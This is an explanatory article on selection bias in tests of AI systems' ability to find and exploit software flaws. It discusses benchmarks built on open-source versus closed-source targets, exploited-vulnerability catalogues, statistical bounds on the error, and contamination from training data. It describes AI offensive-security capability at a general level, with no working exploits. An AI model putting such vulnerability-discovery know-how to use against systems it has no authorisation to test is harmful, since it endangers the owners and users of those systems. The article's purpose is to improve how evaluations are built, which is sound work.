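# Selection bias from testing AI capabilities only on publicly inspectable targets

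## Test targets and why they are usually public

A capability test measures what an AI system can do. AI developers, governments and outside researchers run these tests to judge how useful a system is and how much damage someone could do with it. The target is what the system works on during the test, such as a program, a dataset, a device or an online service. Targets are usually publicly inspectable, meaning that anyone can read their contents.

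Suppose a model finds serious flaws in several open-source programs, whose code anyone can download. A bank runs payment software that only its own staff can read, and a home router runs firmware (the software built into the device) whose code the maker doesn't release. How much can the bank or the router's owner learn from the model's result?

That depends on how closely the tested programs resemble theirs. The population of interest is all the targets that testers want to draw a conclusion about. If the tested targets differ systematically from that population, the result suffers from selection bias. More testing of the same kind does not remove this error. Testing another thousand open-source programs would give a more precise figure for open-source programs, but the bank would learn nothing more about its own. The direction of the error is also not obvious. A model may do better on public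 code because it can read the source or was trained on the same code. It may also do worse, because people have searched popular public code for years and the easy flaws are gone.

### What a capability test consists of

Besides the model and the target, a test has tools, a budget and a grader. In Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt. Most models now work as agents, meaning that software around the model lets it run commands, read files and act on the results. A score therefore measures the model and this software together.

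The budget caps the money, time or number of attempts. A model that succeeds in half of its independent attempts will succeed at least once in three attempts about 88% of the time, so two testers with different budgets can report very different figures for the same model and target.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combines these parts in a way that many later security tests follow. It contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. In the main task, the agent receives a short description of a flaw and the program's code from before the repair, and it has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The grader runs that input on the program's versions from before and after the repair, and the agent passes if only the unrepaired version crashes. Developers of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models have used the benchmark in their system cards, the documents that accompany a model's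 release, so its choice of targets affects what the public learns about those models.

Other tests involve a person and measure uplift, the improvement in what a person or tool achieves with AI help.

### Programs and their flaws

Developers write a program as source code, which is text with readable names and often comments. A compiler turns this text into a binary, the form that machines run and that most commercial vendors ship. Symbols, the names of functions and data, can make a binary easier to understand, but vendors often strip them out. Reverse engineering is working out what a program does from the raw bytes of its binary, without the source code. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) points out that firmware, security appliances and proprietary business software typically reach analysts only as binaries, so analysts must reverse engineer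 them before they can search for flaws.

Anyone who buys the router can in principle obtain its binary. But the bank's payment software runs on the bank's own machines, so an outsider can see only its responses, not its source code or binary.

Security researchers also sort flaws by who knows about them. A zero-day is a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about. An N-day is a disclosed flaw that remains unpatched on some systems. CyberGym can imitate either situation. At its hardest setting the agent gets only the code and may look for any flaw, while at its easiest it also gets the patch, which shows where the flaw was. The difference matters to testers because a description of an N-day, and often its patch, was public before the test, so a model may have learned it during training, a problem known as contamination. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s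 cybersecurity capabilities*, gave this as a reason for turning to zero-days, since a model cannot recall a flaw that nobody had found.

### Two meanings of white-box and black-box

Testers use the words "white-box" and "black-box" for two unrelated things. The older use comes from software testing and concerns the target. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes *black box testing* as a method that examines what an application does without looking at its internal structure, and *white box testing* as one that assumes substantial knowledge of the internals.

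The newer use concerns the AI model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define black-box access as the ability to query a model and observe its outputs. White-box access is full access, which includes inspecting the model's internal activations and training it further. Grey-box access lies in between and might include the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.

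| | Access to the target | Access to the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Only the target's outward behaviour is in view | The evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs |
| White-box | The source code or other internals are in view | The evaluator can examine the model's internals and retrain it |

Access to the target and access to the model vary independently. When Wang and colleagues ran commercial models on CyberGym through a paid interface, the agent had white-box access to each target, including its full source code, while the researchers had black-box access to the models and saw only what they returned. The reverse can happen inside an AI company, where staff could study their own model's activations while it works on a program it can only observe from outside. Any researcher with enough computing power can have white-box access to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters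 anyone can download. For other models, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders' access depends on the developer's discretion and often stops at the black-box level.

The confusion misleads anyone who reads that a test was "black-box" and concludes that the target's code was hidden. The term may instead mean that the model was hidden and the target's code was visible.

### Why evaluators choose public targets

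The first reason test targets are usually public is permission. An open-source licence lets anyone download a program, run it on their own machine and look for faults in it, while testing private software generally requires the owner's consent. Anthropic's rules for flaws that its models find, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, cover open-source software without further condition, but closed-source software only where Anthropic has obtained authorisation for the research. Bug bounties, in which a software owner pays outsiders who report flaws, partly solve this problem, but a tester still needs to see the reports. *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark of 40 bounties across 25 systems, relies on reports that the bounty hunters and the platforms huntr and HackerOne had made public, and on projects that had released their code.

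Public targets also come with records of known flaws, which testers can use as an answer key. Many of these records come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds random inputs to open-source programs and records what breaks. It has found more than 13,000 flaws in about 1,000 projects. For each flaw, it saves an input that triggers it and keeps checking until the developers have fixed it. *ExploitGym* (2026), another security benchmark, calls the contents of such archives "a natural starting point for AI-agent evaluations". A private company may have equally good records of its own past flaws, but outsiders cannot use them.

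If a test has an answer key, a program can grade it. Wang and colleagues chose memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not touch, partly because tools called sanitizers can detect them automatically. Sanitizers add checks to a program when the compiler builds it, and these checks stop the program with an error report as soon as it misuses memory. The choice is also defensible because such flaws account for more than 70% of the most severe cases in industry reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it confines them mainly to programs written in C and C++, where these flaws chiefly occur. Tests outside security also favour automatic checks. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, takes reported problems from popular public Python projects and grades each solution by running the project's own test suite.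 Anthropic lists speed, low cost and reproducibility as advantages of grading by code, whereas human graders are slow and expensive.

Anyone who doubts a result on a public target can repeat the test. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) made reproducibility a design goal of *CyberGym-E2E*, a successor to CyberGym with 920 flaws from 139 open-source projects. They publish the data, the testing software and a container for every step, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Another team can then start from the same state years later. Private targets rule out much of this. They reduce contamination, but *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) objects that they give authority over the result to whoever controls the test.

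Cost is another reason test targets are usually public. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources, as most evaluators are. Shi and colleagues built most of their pipeline from software and AI agents and kept human experts for checking the results. Spence and colleagues instead wrote 19 private programs from scratch, so that no model could have seen them. With the protective layers and the grading software, this took more than 5,000 hours of expert work, or over 260 hours per program. Few research groups could afford to do this once, and fewer could repeat it each time the programs leaked.

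These conveniences narrow the sample even within open-source software. OSS-Fuzz covers projects whose developers opted in, and who presumably care more than most about security testing. Shi and colleagues then dropped about half of their candidate flaws because the developers' notes on the repair were uninformative or covered unrelated matters, which left about 1,400. They dropped another 15% for reasons such as being unable to identify the faulty version or reproduce the flaw, and roughly 400 more because the AI agent could not build the project, could not find its tests, or had to alter the build too heavily. Human experts rejected about a quarter of the remainder, for example because a project's tests did not cover the relevant code well enough. The first version of the benchmark had 615 tasks, a little over a fifth of the starting number. Each exclusion is reasonable, since a task with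 a broken build measures nothing, but together they favour projects with tidy records, working builds and thorough tests. A neglected program inside a company may have none of these.

### Anthropic's published cases

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic explained how such considerations shaped their evidence from tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company at first gave only to selected partners. For each run, they put the target program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet. A short prompt instructed the model to find a security flaw, and the model could then read the code, run the program and check whether suspected flaws were real. The team made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. Testers can freely make that many attempts on a local copy of a public program, but not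 on a bank's live system.

The flaws that they describe are mainly memory-safety flaws, and they give four reasons, roughly in order of priority:

- Critical software such as operating systems and web browsers is largely written in languages that permit these flaws.
- Experts have audited this software so often that the flaws still in it are hard to find, which makes it a good test of ability.
- Sanitizers make the findings easy to verify. When an earlier Claude model reported 112 flaws in the Firefox browser, all 112 turned out to be real.
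- The team has long experience with this class of flaw and can check such findings efficiently.

The software's importance makes the results worth caring about, but it does not make them representative of other software. Choosing targets because they are easy to check or because the team knows them well is a matter of convenience. Tests on heavily audited code may even underestimate a model's ability, because a model that finds flaws in OpenBSD might find more in private code that few people have reviewed, provided it could read that code.

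Ease of checking also affects which kinds of bugs the evidence covers. A program with a logic flaw runs without crashing but does something its designers never intended, such as letting a user log in without a password, so a sanitizer has nothing to detect. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found many logic flaws, but that their near-perfect method of validation does not work for these.

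Disclosure rules narrowed the published record again. Anthropic reports a flaw to the program's maintainers and withholds the details until they have repaired it or a deadline has passed. In April, Carlini and colleagues could discuss fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, because the rest were still unpatched. All the flaw-finding cases they described in detail came from open-source software. The team had also found flaws in closed-source products, working offline and within the owners' bounty rules, but none of these had yet been patched and made public. For many unpublished findings, the team posted cryptographic fingerprints that will let readers confirm later that the documents existed in April. Until then, readers have to take those findings on trust. The partners' own results were even less visible at first. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share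 Mythos findings beyond the programme*, Anthropic initially had partners keep findings within their organisations and later allowed them to inform regulators, maintainers and the press.

The backlog has shrunk since then but remains large. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November. Maintainers had patched 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. About 30,000 more candidates had not had outside review, because human checking is the slowest step. Publication should speed up somewhat for flaws reported from 1 January 2027, when Anthropic shortens its normal deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. However, the dashboard covers only open-source projects.

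### How common convenience sampling is

Choosing test items because they are easy to obtain is called convenience sampling, and it also happens outside security. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest count, based on a review of how researchers build benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers read these, kept 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

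Of the 445 papers, 12.3% used only items from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% used such items for part of their benchmark. In total, about 39% used at least some convenience sampling. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, in which researchers define the full range of possible tasks and draw from it by chance, and 7.0% used random sampling alone. More often, researchers picked items deliberately to cover a range of cases (55.2%) or filtered a larger set by fixed rules (46.2%). These shares overlap because many papers combined methods.

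Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that people can handle on paper, so a benchmark made of them contains few awkward large numbers, and a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles such numbers. Adding more AIME questions would not help, because they all have to be solvable without a calculator.

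The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages also measure something slightly different from reliance on public targets. Under this coding scheme, a team that filters OSS-Fuzz records by strict rules is not relying on convenience alone, even though all its targets are open-source. Random sampling would also yield only public targets if the researchers drew from a list of public programs.

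The review covers papers only through 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review or that appeared only at specialist conferences. CyberGym, BountyBench and the other security benchmarks described here all came later. The review's percentages reflect how academic researchers built language-model tests up to 2024 and may not hold for the security tests AI companies now rely on.

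## Tested software, attacked software and the size of the possible error

Testers favour open-source software because they need permission, an answer key and a result that others can repeat. Attackers need none of these, so they may concentrate on different software. The possible error in a public-only test depends on how much of the software of interest is private and on how differently a model performs on it. Published figures give a rough idea of the private share, but the difference in performance is much harder to estimate.

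### Where security benchmarks find their targets

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares ten earlier security benchmarks with its own, DeepBinary. In seven of the ten, the agent works with source code: SEC-bench, SEC-bench Pro, CyberGym, CyberGym-E2E, ExploitGym, ExploitBench and FuzzingBrain-Bench. KEX-bench and MobileCybench rely at least partly on binaries. SRE-Bench, the set of 19 private programs that Spence and colleagues wrote, uses only binaries. The table follows this comparison and adds BountyBench. Exploiting a flaw means turning it into a working attack.

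| Benchmark | Agent's task | Targets | Binaries only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | Reproduce a disclosed flaw | Open-source projects | No |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a disclosed flaw | 188 open-source projects | No |
| BountyBench | Work on flaws that earned bounties | 25 systems with published code | No |
| ExploitGym | Exploit a known flaw | Software supplied with source code, including kernels | No |
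| ExploitBench | Exploit a known flaw | Software supplied with source code | No |
| KEX-bench | Exploit a known flaw | Operating-system kernels | At least partly |
| CyberGym-E2E | Discover flaws | 139 open-source projects | No |
| FuzzingBrain-Bench | Discover flaws | Software supplied with source code | No |
| SEC-bench Pro | Discover flaws in named source files | Software supplied with source code | No |
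| MobileCybench | Discover flaws | Mobile software | At least partly |
| SRE-Bench | Reverse engineer a program | 19 private programs written for the test | Yes |
| DeepBinary | Discover flaws | 12 components of the Windows kernel | Yes |

DeepBinary tests whether an agent can find unknown flaws in closed-source binaries without a hint about where to look, which none of the ten earlier benchmarks does. Kim and colleagues report that OpenAI has already used it to evaluate GPT-6.2, and that Anthropic has dropped CyberGym from its system card as saturated. A benchmark is saturated when recent models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them.

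DeepBinary covers only a small part of closed-source software. All twelve targets belong to the core of one operating system. A flaw counts only if the agent can use it to crash that core, so one that gives a user extra rights without causing a crash doesn't count.

A benchmark can also use a binary whose source code is public. Spence and colleagues describe ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild well-known open-source programs such as SQLite and FFmpeg from their binaries and documentation. They also compare SRE-Bench with seven earlier benchmarks that include reverse engineering. Four of these take their tasks from capture-the-flag contests, security competitions whose solutions are often online. CREBench uses 48 small programs, of which 39 are slightly modified open-source projects. AgentRE-Bench and CrackMeBench use programs written for the purpose, but these average only 63.5 and 36.1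 lines of code. A benchmark that uses binaries may therefore still have targets that are public or that don't resemble commercial software.

### Which software attackers exploit

Spence and colleagues give two figures to show how much closed-source software matters, though both need some qualification. They report that 46.5% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities come from vendors that do not release source code. They also cite Google for the claim that more than 48% of the zero-days exploited in 2025 affected proprietary enterprise software.

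The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*. Each entry names a vendor and a product, but no field records whether the source code is public. Someone had to classify the vendors to arrive at 46.5%, and Spence and colleagues do not explain their rule where they give the figure. The rule matters because many vendors publish some of their code and keep the rest private.

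Vendor counts suggest that 46.5% understates the share of flaws in closed-source products. *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a public tally of the catalogue, showed 1,590 entries on 10 May 2026. Microsoft had 370 of them, or 23%. Microsoft and nine other vendors that sell mainly closed-source products (Apple, Cisco, Adobe, Oracle, Ivanti, D-Link, Fortinet, VMware and Citrix) had 806, or 50.7%. Including smaller closed-source vendors would raise the total further. The catalogue's growth since May does not explain the gap, because 806 would still be 47% of the 1,715 entries in a later copy at CIRCL's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*.

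The figure is much lower if vendors that publish important parts of their code are excluded. Without Apple and Oracle, the remaining eight vendors account for 42.2% of the May entries. Microsoft also publishes a good deal of code, and excluding it too leaves 18.9%. That is not a sensible estimate of the closed-source share, because it counts Windows as open. Classifying products instead of vendors would avoid this problem.

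Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch was public. It groups the affected products by intended customer, not by whether their code is proprietary. Enterprise technology, meaning software and devices made for organisations, had 43 of the flaws, or 48%. The other 47 were in end-user products, including 39 in desktop and mobile operating systems, some of which are closed-source, such as Windows. SecurityWeek's account of the Google data attributes 25 of the 90 flaws to Microsoft and 8 to Apple. The proprietary share is therefore probably above 48%, but Charrier and colleagues do not calculate it.

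The exploited flaws also differ in kind from those in the benchmarks. Memory-safety flaws, on which CyberGym concentrates, made up roughly 35% of the exploited flaws in Google's count. Attackers of enterprise products often used command injection, in which a program runs an outsider's text as a command, or bypassed login checks. A sanitizer for memory errors does not detect either kind of attack.

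### What the catalogues leave out

Both sources record only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw enters the catalogue only if it has a CVE ID (a public identification number), reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. Failed attempts count, including attacks on decoy machines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, adds in *KEVology* that the flaw must matter to US federal civilian interests.

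These conditions can exclude even important flaws in common products. Beardsley gives the example of BlackLotus, a Windows flaw that was still excluded in January 2026. Fixing it takes some effort and expertise, and CISA could not realistically tell federal agencies to stop using Windows.

The bank's payment software is even less likely to appear in the catalogue. CVE IDs identify publicly known flaws, and a flaw that exists only in one bank's own software would rarely get one. The catalogue therefore contains almost no information about in-house software, however often criminals attack it.

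Charrier and colleagues warn of a similar gap in Google's data. They attribute 14 of the 90 flaws to edge devices (routers, firewalls and similar equipment at the border of an organisation's network). They expect the real number to be higher, because most such devices lack monitoring software to detect intrusions.

The security company VulnCheck keeps a list with looser rules than CISA's catalogue, requiring neither an available remedy nor relevance to US agencies. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), edge devices had the most exploited flaws in 2025, with 191, followed by content management systems (the software behind many websites) with 163, other open-source software with 129 and server software with 104. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts another 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, a third of them in content management systems. Many of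 those were in WordPress plugins, whose code is usually public. By this count, public code makes up a larger part of attacked software than CISA's catalogue suggests.

However, the mix also depends on who looks for flaws. Patchstack and Wordfence, two WordPress security companies, were the first to report 90 of the 495 flaws. VulnCheck notes that the number of exploited flaws rose from 2024 as these companies and a third, WPScan, began issuing many more CVE IDs for plugins. A similar effort on router firmware might have added more closed-source flaws to the list.

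CISA's catalogue omits exploited flaws in both edge devices and open-source software. Garrity (2026), in *Network Edge Device Report 2026*, found that it listed only 23.7% of the exploited edge-device flaws that VulnCheck tracks. The security firm Miggo found that it missed 88% of exploits in open-source software, according to BetaNews' *KEV catalog missing 88 percent of exploits*. VulnCheck and Miggo sell security products and benefit from pointing out such gaps, but CISA never meant its catalogue to be complete.

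Public and private software overlap. Beardsley cites Log4Shell, a flaw in an open-source logging component, and Heartbleed, a flaw in an open-source encryption library, as examples of flaws that reach hundreds or thousands of products. Many of those products are closed-source, so testing an open-source component gives some information about the products that contain it, though not about the code their makers wrote themselves.

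### The error of a public-only test

Let w be the public share of the population, P the model's success rate on public targets and Q its success rate on private ones. The true success rate across the population is wP + (1 − w)Q. A test on public targets alone gives P, so its error is

P − [wP + (1 − w)Q] = (1 − w)(P − Q).

The error disappears if every target is public or if the model does equally well on both kinds.

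If the private share is the 46.5% from Spence and colleagues, then w = 0.535. Suppose the model succeeds on 80% of public targets. The table shows the result for four values of Q. All the success rates are invented.

| Success on private targets (Q) | True rate | Error of the 80% result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.8% | 37.2 points too high |
| 30% | 56.8% | 23.2 points too high |
| 82% | 80.9% | 0.9 points too low |
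| 100% | 89.3% | 9.3 points too low |

If nobody has measured Q, the true rate could lie anywhere between 42.8% and 89.3%. The lower limit comes from assuming failure on every unobserved case, and the upper limit from assuming success on every one. The distance between them equals the unobserved share, here 46.5 points. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that observed cases, however many there are, provide no information about the outcomes of unobserved ones. The economist Charles Manski derived limits of this kind in 1989 for data with missing outcomes, as *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes.

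A tester who needs a single number could use the midpoint of the interval, about 66%. Dominitz and Manski calculated that, with K tested targets, the expected squared error of this guess is at most ¼[w²/K + (1 − w)²]. More testing reduces only the first term, which at 1,000 targets is about 750 times smaller than the second. Even after unlimited testing on public software, the guess could still be off by about 23 points.

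The limits are lopsided because P is high. A model that succeeds on 80% of public targets can't do much better on private ones, but it could do far worse. If P were 20%, the true rate would lie between 10.7% and 57.2%, and the test could understate ability by up to 37.2 points. This matters for safety tests, where a low score may reassure people. The limits show how large the error could be in each direction, but not which direction is more likely.

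Statisticians have long found such limits uncomfortably wide. William Cochran used them in 1953 for surveys with missing answers but gave them up because the results were so conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Assumptions can narrow the limits. If a tester could justify assuming that Q lies within 20 points of P, the example's interval would shrink to between 70.7% and 89.3%. If the tester could instead show that the model does no better on private targets than on public ones, the interval would be 42.8% to 80%. Stating the assumption lets readers dispute it, whereas a score of 80% alone depends on the unstated assumption that P and Q are equal.

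Uncertainty about w, the private share, matters too, though less than ignorance of Q. If P is 80% and Q is 30%, the error is 30 points when w is 60% and 15 points when w is 30%. The right value of w also depends on what the tester wants to know. For questions about known attacks, the private share of exploited flaws is suitable. Someone concerned with damage might weight each product by the number of people who depend on it, and the bank cares only about its own systems.

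A tester also can't get P − Q by subtracting a DeepBinary result from a CyberGym score. CyberGym reports the share of known flaws that an agent reproduces, while DeepBinary counts distinct discoveries because it has no complete list of flaws to find. The CyberGym budget was 100 steps in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, whereas the DeepBinary budget is 3 million tokens of model output. A usable estimate requires the same model, tools, budget, task and grader on both kinds of target.

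### When testers choose among the targets

The formula above treats the tested public targets as typical of public software. But testers also select among public programs, for example by keeping those with working builds and tidy records. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that covers any kind of selection:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population that the testers examined, and σ is the standard deviation of outcomes across the whole population. The term ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between whether a target was selected and the model's success on it. If ρ is positive, the testers tended to pick targets on which the model does well, so the score is too high.

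The identity follows from giving each target a marker of 1 if the testers examined it and 0 if they did not. The average outcome in the sample minus the average in the population equals the covariance between marker and outcome, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the marker's standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by f gives the formula. The formula holds however the testers chose their targets, provided they recorded the outcomes correctly.

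Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testers examine 1,000 of 10,000 targets, the correlation is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Then f is 0.1, the square root is 3, and the error is 0.05 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6 points. A standard deviation of 0.4 fits a model that succeeds on 80% of the whole population. It would succeed on 86% of the tested targets and about 79% of the untested ones. This seven-point gap would be easy to miss, but the resulting error is about five times the typical error of a random sample of the same size.

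Meng also converts this loss into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen targets that would give an equally accurate answer on average. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) approximates it as f/(1 − f) divided by ρ². In the example, the 1,000 tested targets have an effective sample size of about 44.

The error is far larger in the earlier case with P at 80% and Q at 30%. It is 23.2 points, which is typical of a random sample of four or five targets. If a tester could draw even ten programs at random from all software, public and private, the result would on average be closer to the truth than a score from every public program. With Q at 82%, the selection error would be smaller than the ordinary sampling error of a test with 1,000 targets, and the public test would work well.

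Meng developed the identity partly to explain the polls before the 2016 US presidential election. Voters who supported Donald Trump were slightly less likely to report it in a large survey, with a correlation of about −0.005. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as honest answers from 400 randomly chosen voters. Meng warns that larger samples also narrow the error margins, which makes a false result look more precise.

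Pollsters learn their error once the votes are counted, which is why Meng could calculate the correlation. After a capability test, no later event reveals how the model would have done on every private program. So testers can use the identity to calculate how much error a given correlation would produce, but they can't calculate the correlation itself from their own data.

### Reweighting by type of target

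Survey researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by reweighting it. They divide the population into groups, measure the average within each group, and weight each average by the group's share of the population. Testers could do the same with kinds of software.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the population is 40% system libraries, 40% web applications and 20% router firmware. A benchmark contains 900 libraries and 100 web applications, and the model succeeds on 90% of the libraries and 50% of the web applications, for a raw score of 86%. Libraries and web applications are equally common in the population, so each should count for half of the tested part. Reweighting them this way corrects for the benchmark's excess of libraries and lowers the score to 70%.

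Weighting can't make up for the missing firmware tests, because there is no firmware result to weight. The two tested types contribute 0.4 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 56 percentage points to the overall rate. Firmware, the remaining 20% of the population, contributes between 0 and 20 points, so the true rate lies between 56% and 76%. A tester who reports 70% for the whole population has assumed that the model does as well on firmware as on the average of the other two types.

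Reweighting can also fail for types that the benchmark includes. The tested web applications must resemble the untested ones in everything that affects the model's success. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) states this formally as the condition that, within each type, unobserved outcomes follow the same distribution as observed ones. The data determine a single answer only if this condition holds. It may well be false if all 100 tested web applications are open-source and most web applications in the population belong to companies that hide their code. Dividing the programs into finer types does not help if the tested programs in every type are all public.

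Heavy weights also make the result noisier, since the 100 web applications now have half the total weight. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the usual adjusted sample size accounts for this extra noise but not for any remaining selection bias. The adjusted sample size can therefore make a reweighted result look more trustworthy than it is.

Political polls again show how much bias can remain after a careful correction. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examined a large survey from the 2024 US presidential election. The pollsters had used sample matching, which selects respondents who resemble the population in known characteristics. In the largest states, the effective sample size was still more than 99% below the actual one. Pollsters at least know the electorate's age, education and region from official statistics,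 whereas testers have no census of private software. If testers take their weights from a catalogue of exploited flaws, those weights will have the same gaps as the catalogue.

### Why the direction of the error is hard to predict

Several features of public targets raise a model's score. When the source code is visible, the model can skip reverse engineering. Automatic grading can also help, because the model can often run the grader's sanitizer to check its guesses. On a web service that it sees only from outside, it may get no clear signal that an attempt has failed. Exposure to the target during training usually raises the score too.

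Past scrutiny can lower a model's score, because the easiest flaws are already gone. For example, a model that finds 90% of easy flaws and 20% of hard ones would find 76 of the 100 flaws in a program with 80 easy flaws and 20 hard ones. If earlier searchers had already removed 75 of the easy flaws, the same model would find an average of 8.5 of the remaining 25, or 34%. With these invented numbers, a test on the audited program would badly understate what the model could do on a neglected one.

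Attack data suggest that easy flaws survive in some closed-source products. Charrier and colleagues found that exploited security and networking products often failed to check their input or to verify a user's rights properly, which they call basic failures. Browsers, which security researchers have tested heavily for years, accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days, and they take this as a sign that the hardening works. CyberScoop reports that many network devices run on code that has not changed radically in about a decade.

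This evidence is indirect. Attackers may search firewalls harder than other products because firewalls guard the way into a network, and a count of exploited flaws doesn't show how many flaws an average device contains. Charrier and colleagues also acknowledge that browser attackers have become better at hiding. Closed-source software is not always neglected, either. Kim and colleagues identified 228 flaws that Microsoft repaired through security updates in eleven of the twelve Windows components they studied.

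The argument from past scrutiny applies to a search for zero-days in the current version of OpenBSD or Firefox, but not to CyberGym, which uses old program versions that still contain the known flaws. OSS-Fuzz found many of these flaws automatically, so the benchmark may contain many relatively easy ones. Tests on the same open-source project could therefore understate a model's ability in a zero-day search and overstate it in a benchmark of past flaws.

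The direction of the error may also differ between models. Spence and colleagues found that removing names from a binary hurt weak models badly but barely affected the strongest model. A weak model could lose more from not having source code than it gains from easier flaws in neglected private software, so a public test would overstate its ability. A stronger model might lose little without the source and gain more from the easy flaws, so the same test would understate its ability.

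## Public targets the model has already seen

AI developers train language models on huge amounts of public text and code, often including the programs that testers later use as targets. Because of this contamination, a model may recall an exact answer, such as the published repair for a flaw. Even if it remembers nothing about the flaw, it may recognise the program and know what it does and how its parts fit together. Developers can also raise scores on a public test through optimisation. They can adjust a model, or the software around it, until it does well on a known benchmark, but the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

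### How these effects differ from selection bias

Selection bias comes from which programs testers choose, but recall of published answers can inflate a model's score even on a representative sample. Suppose testers draw 100 programs at random from all public software, each with one known flaw, and a model can find 60 of the flaws by analysing the code. If it also remembers the published answers for half of the other 40, it scores 80%. That score overstates by 20 points how often the model would find flaws that nobody has written about.

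Recognition is harder to classify, because a model that knows FFmpeg, a popular open-source video tool, will also work on it more easily outside the test, whether for a defender or an attacker. The high score is therefore correct for FFmpeg, and misleads only when someone applies it to the bank's payment software, which the model has never seen.

The earlier formula can show both effects. As before, P and Q are the model's real success rates on public and private targets, and w is the public share of the population. If M is the score that the testers measure, the total error is

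M − [wP + (1 − w)Q] = (M − P) + (1 − w)(P − Q).

Recall and test optimisation mostly add to the first term. Recognition adds to the second, so it is one cause of selection bias. In the example, M is 80% and P is 60%. If Q is 40% and half the population is public, the true rate is 50%. M is then 30 points too high, with 20 points coming from recall and 10 from the difference between public and private software.

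Testers easily confuse these effects because they usually see only M. Even if they also test private programs, they learn only that the model scores 80% on the public set and 40% on the private one. Recall, recognition, optimisation or harder private programs could each explain the gap. The remedy depends on the cause, since new tasks from the same public projects would remove recall but not recognition.

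### One task on three programs

Spence and colleagues argue that recognition is a particular problem in tests of reverse engineering, because an agent that recognises a program already has much of the answer. In most other security tests, they say, only exact leakage is a concern.

To check this, they gave two models the same compression task on three different programs. Minimal is a private program of about 1,100 lines, written from scratch. The gzip variant is a widely available compression program with about 200 lines changed. RevCompress is a large private program, also written from scratch. They compiled each one in the same eight ways, varying compiler optimisation, symbols and how the program includes its libraries, and added no protective layers. A build counted as solved only if the model passed all six graded parts.

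| Program | Model | Builds solved | Mean score (of 6) | Cost per build | Minutes per build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | 6.00 | $0.90 | 4.5 |
| Minimal | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | 6.00 | $1.60 | 7.0 |
| Gzip variant | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | 6.00 | $2.19 | 9.9 |
| Gzip variant | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | 6.00 | $2.78 | 10.8 |
| RevCompress | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 8 | 5.62 | $31.45 | 94.6 |
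| RevCompress | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 8 | 3.75 | $24.37 | 97.4 |

Minimal shows that a private program is not necessarily hard. A tester who used only small private programs would have seen perfect scores, and might have concluded that familiarity with public code makes no difference. RevCompress cost roughly 10 to 30 times as much as the other two. For GPT-5.6 Sol, cost is more informative than the success rate, which fell by only one build.

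The comparison covers only one task, three programs and two models. The eight builds of each program share source code, so they are not independent tests. Spence and colleagues attribute the easy success on the gzip variant to its public source code, but RevCompress may also be more complex than the gzip variant. Testing a private program as complex as the gzip variant would help separate the two explanations.

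### Memory in a public coding test

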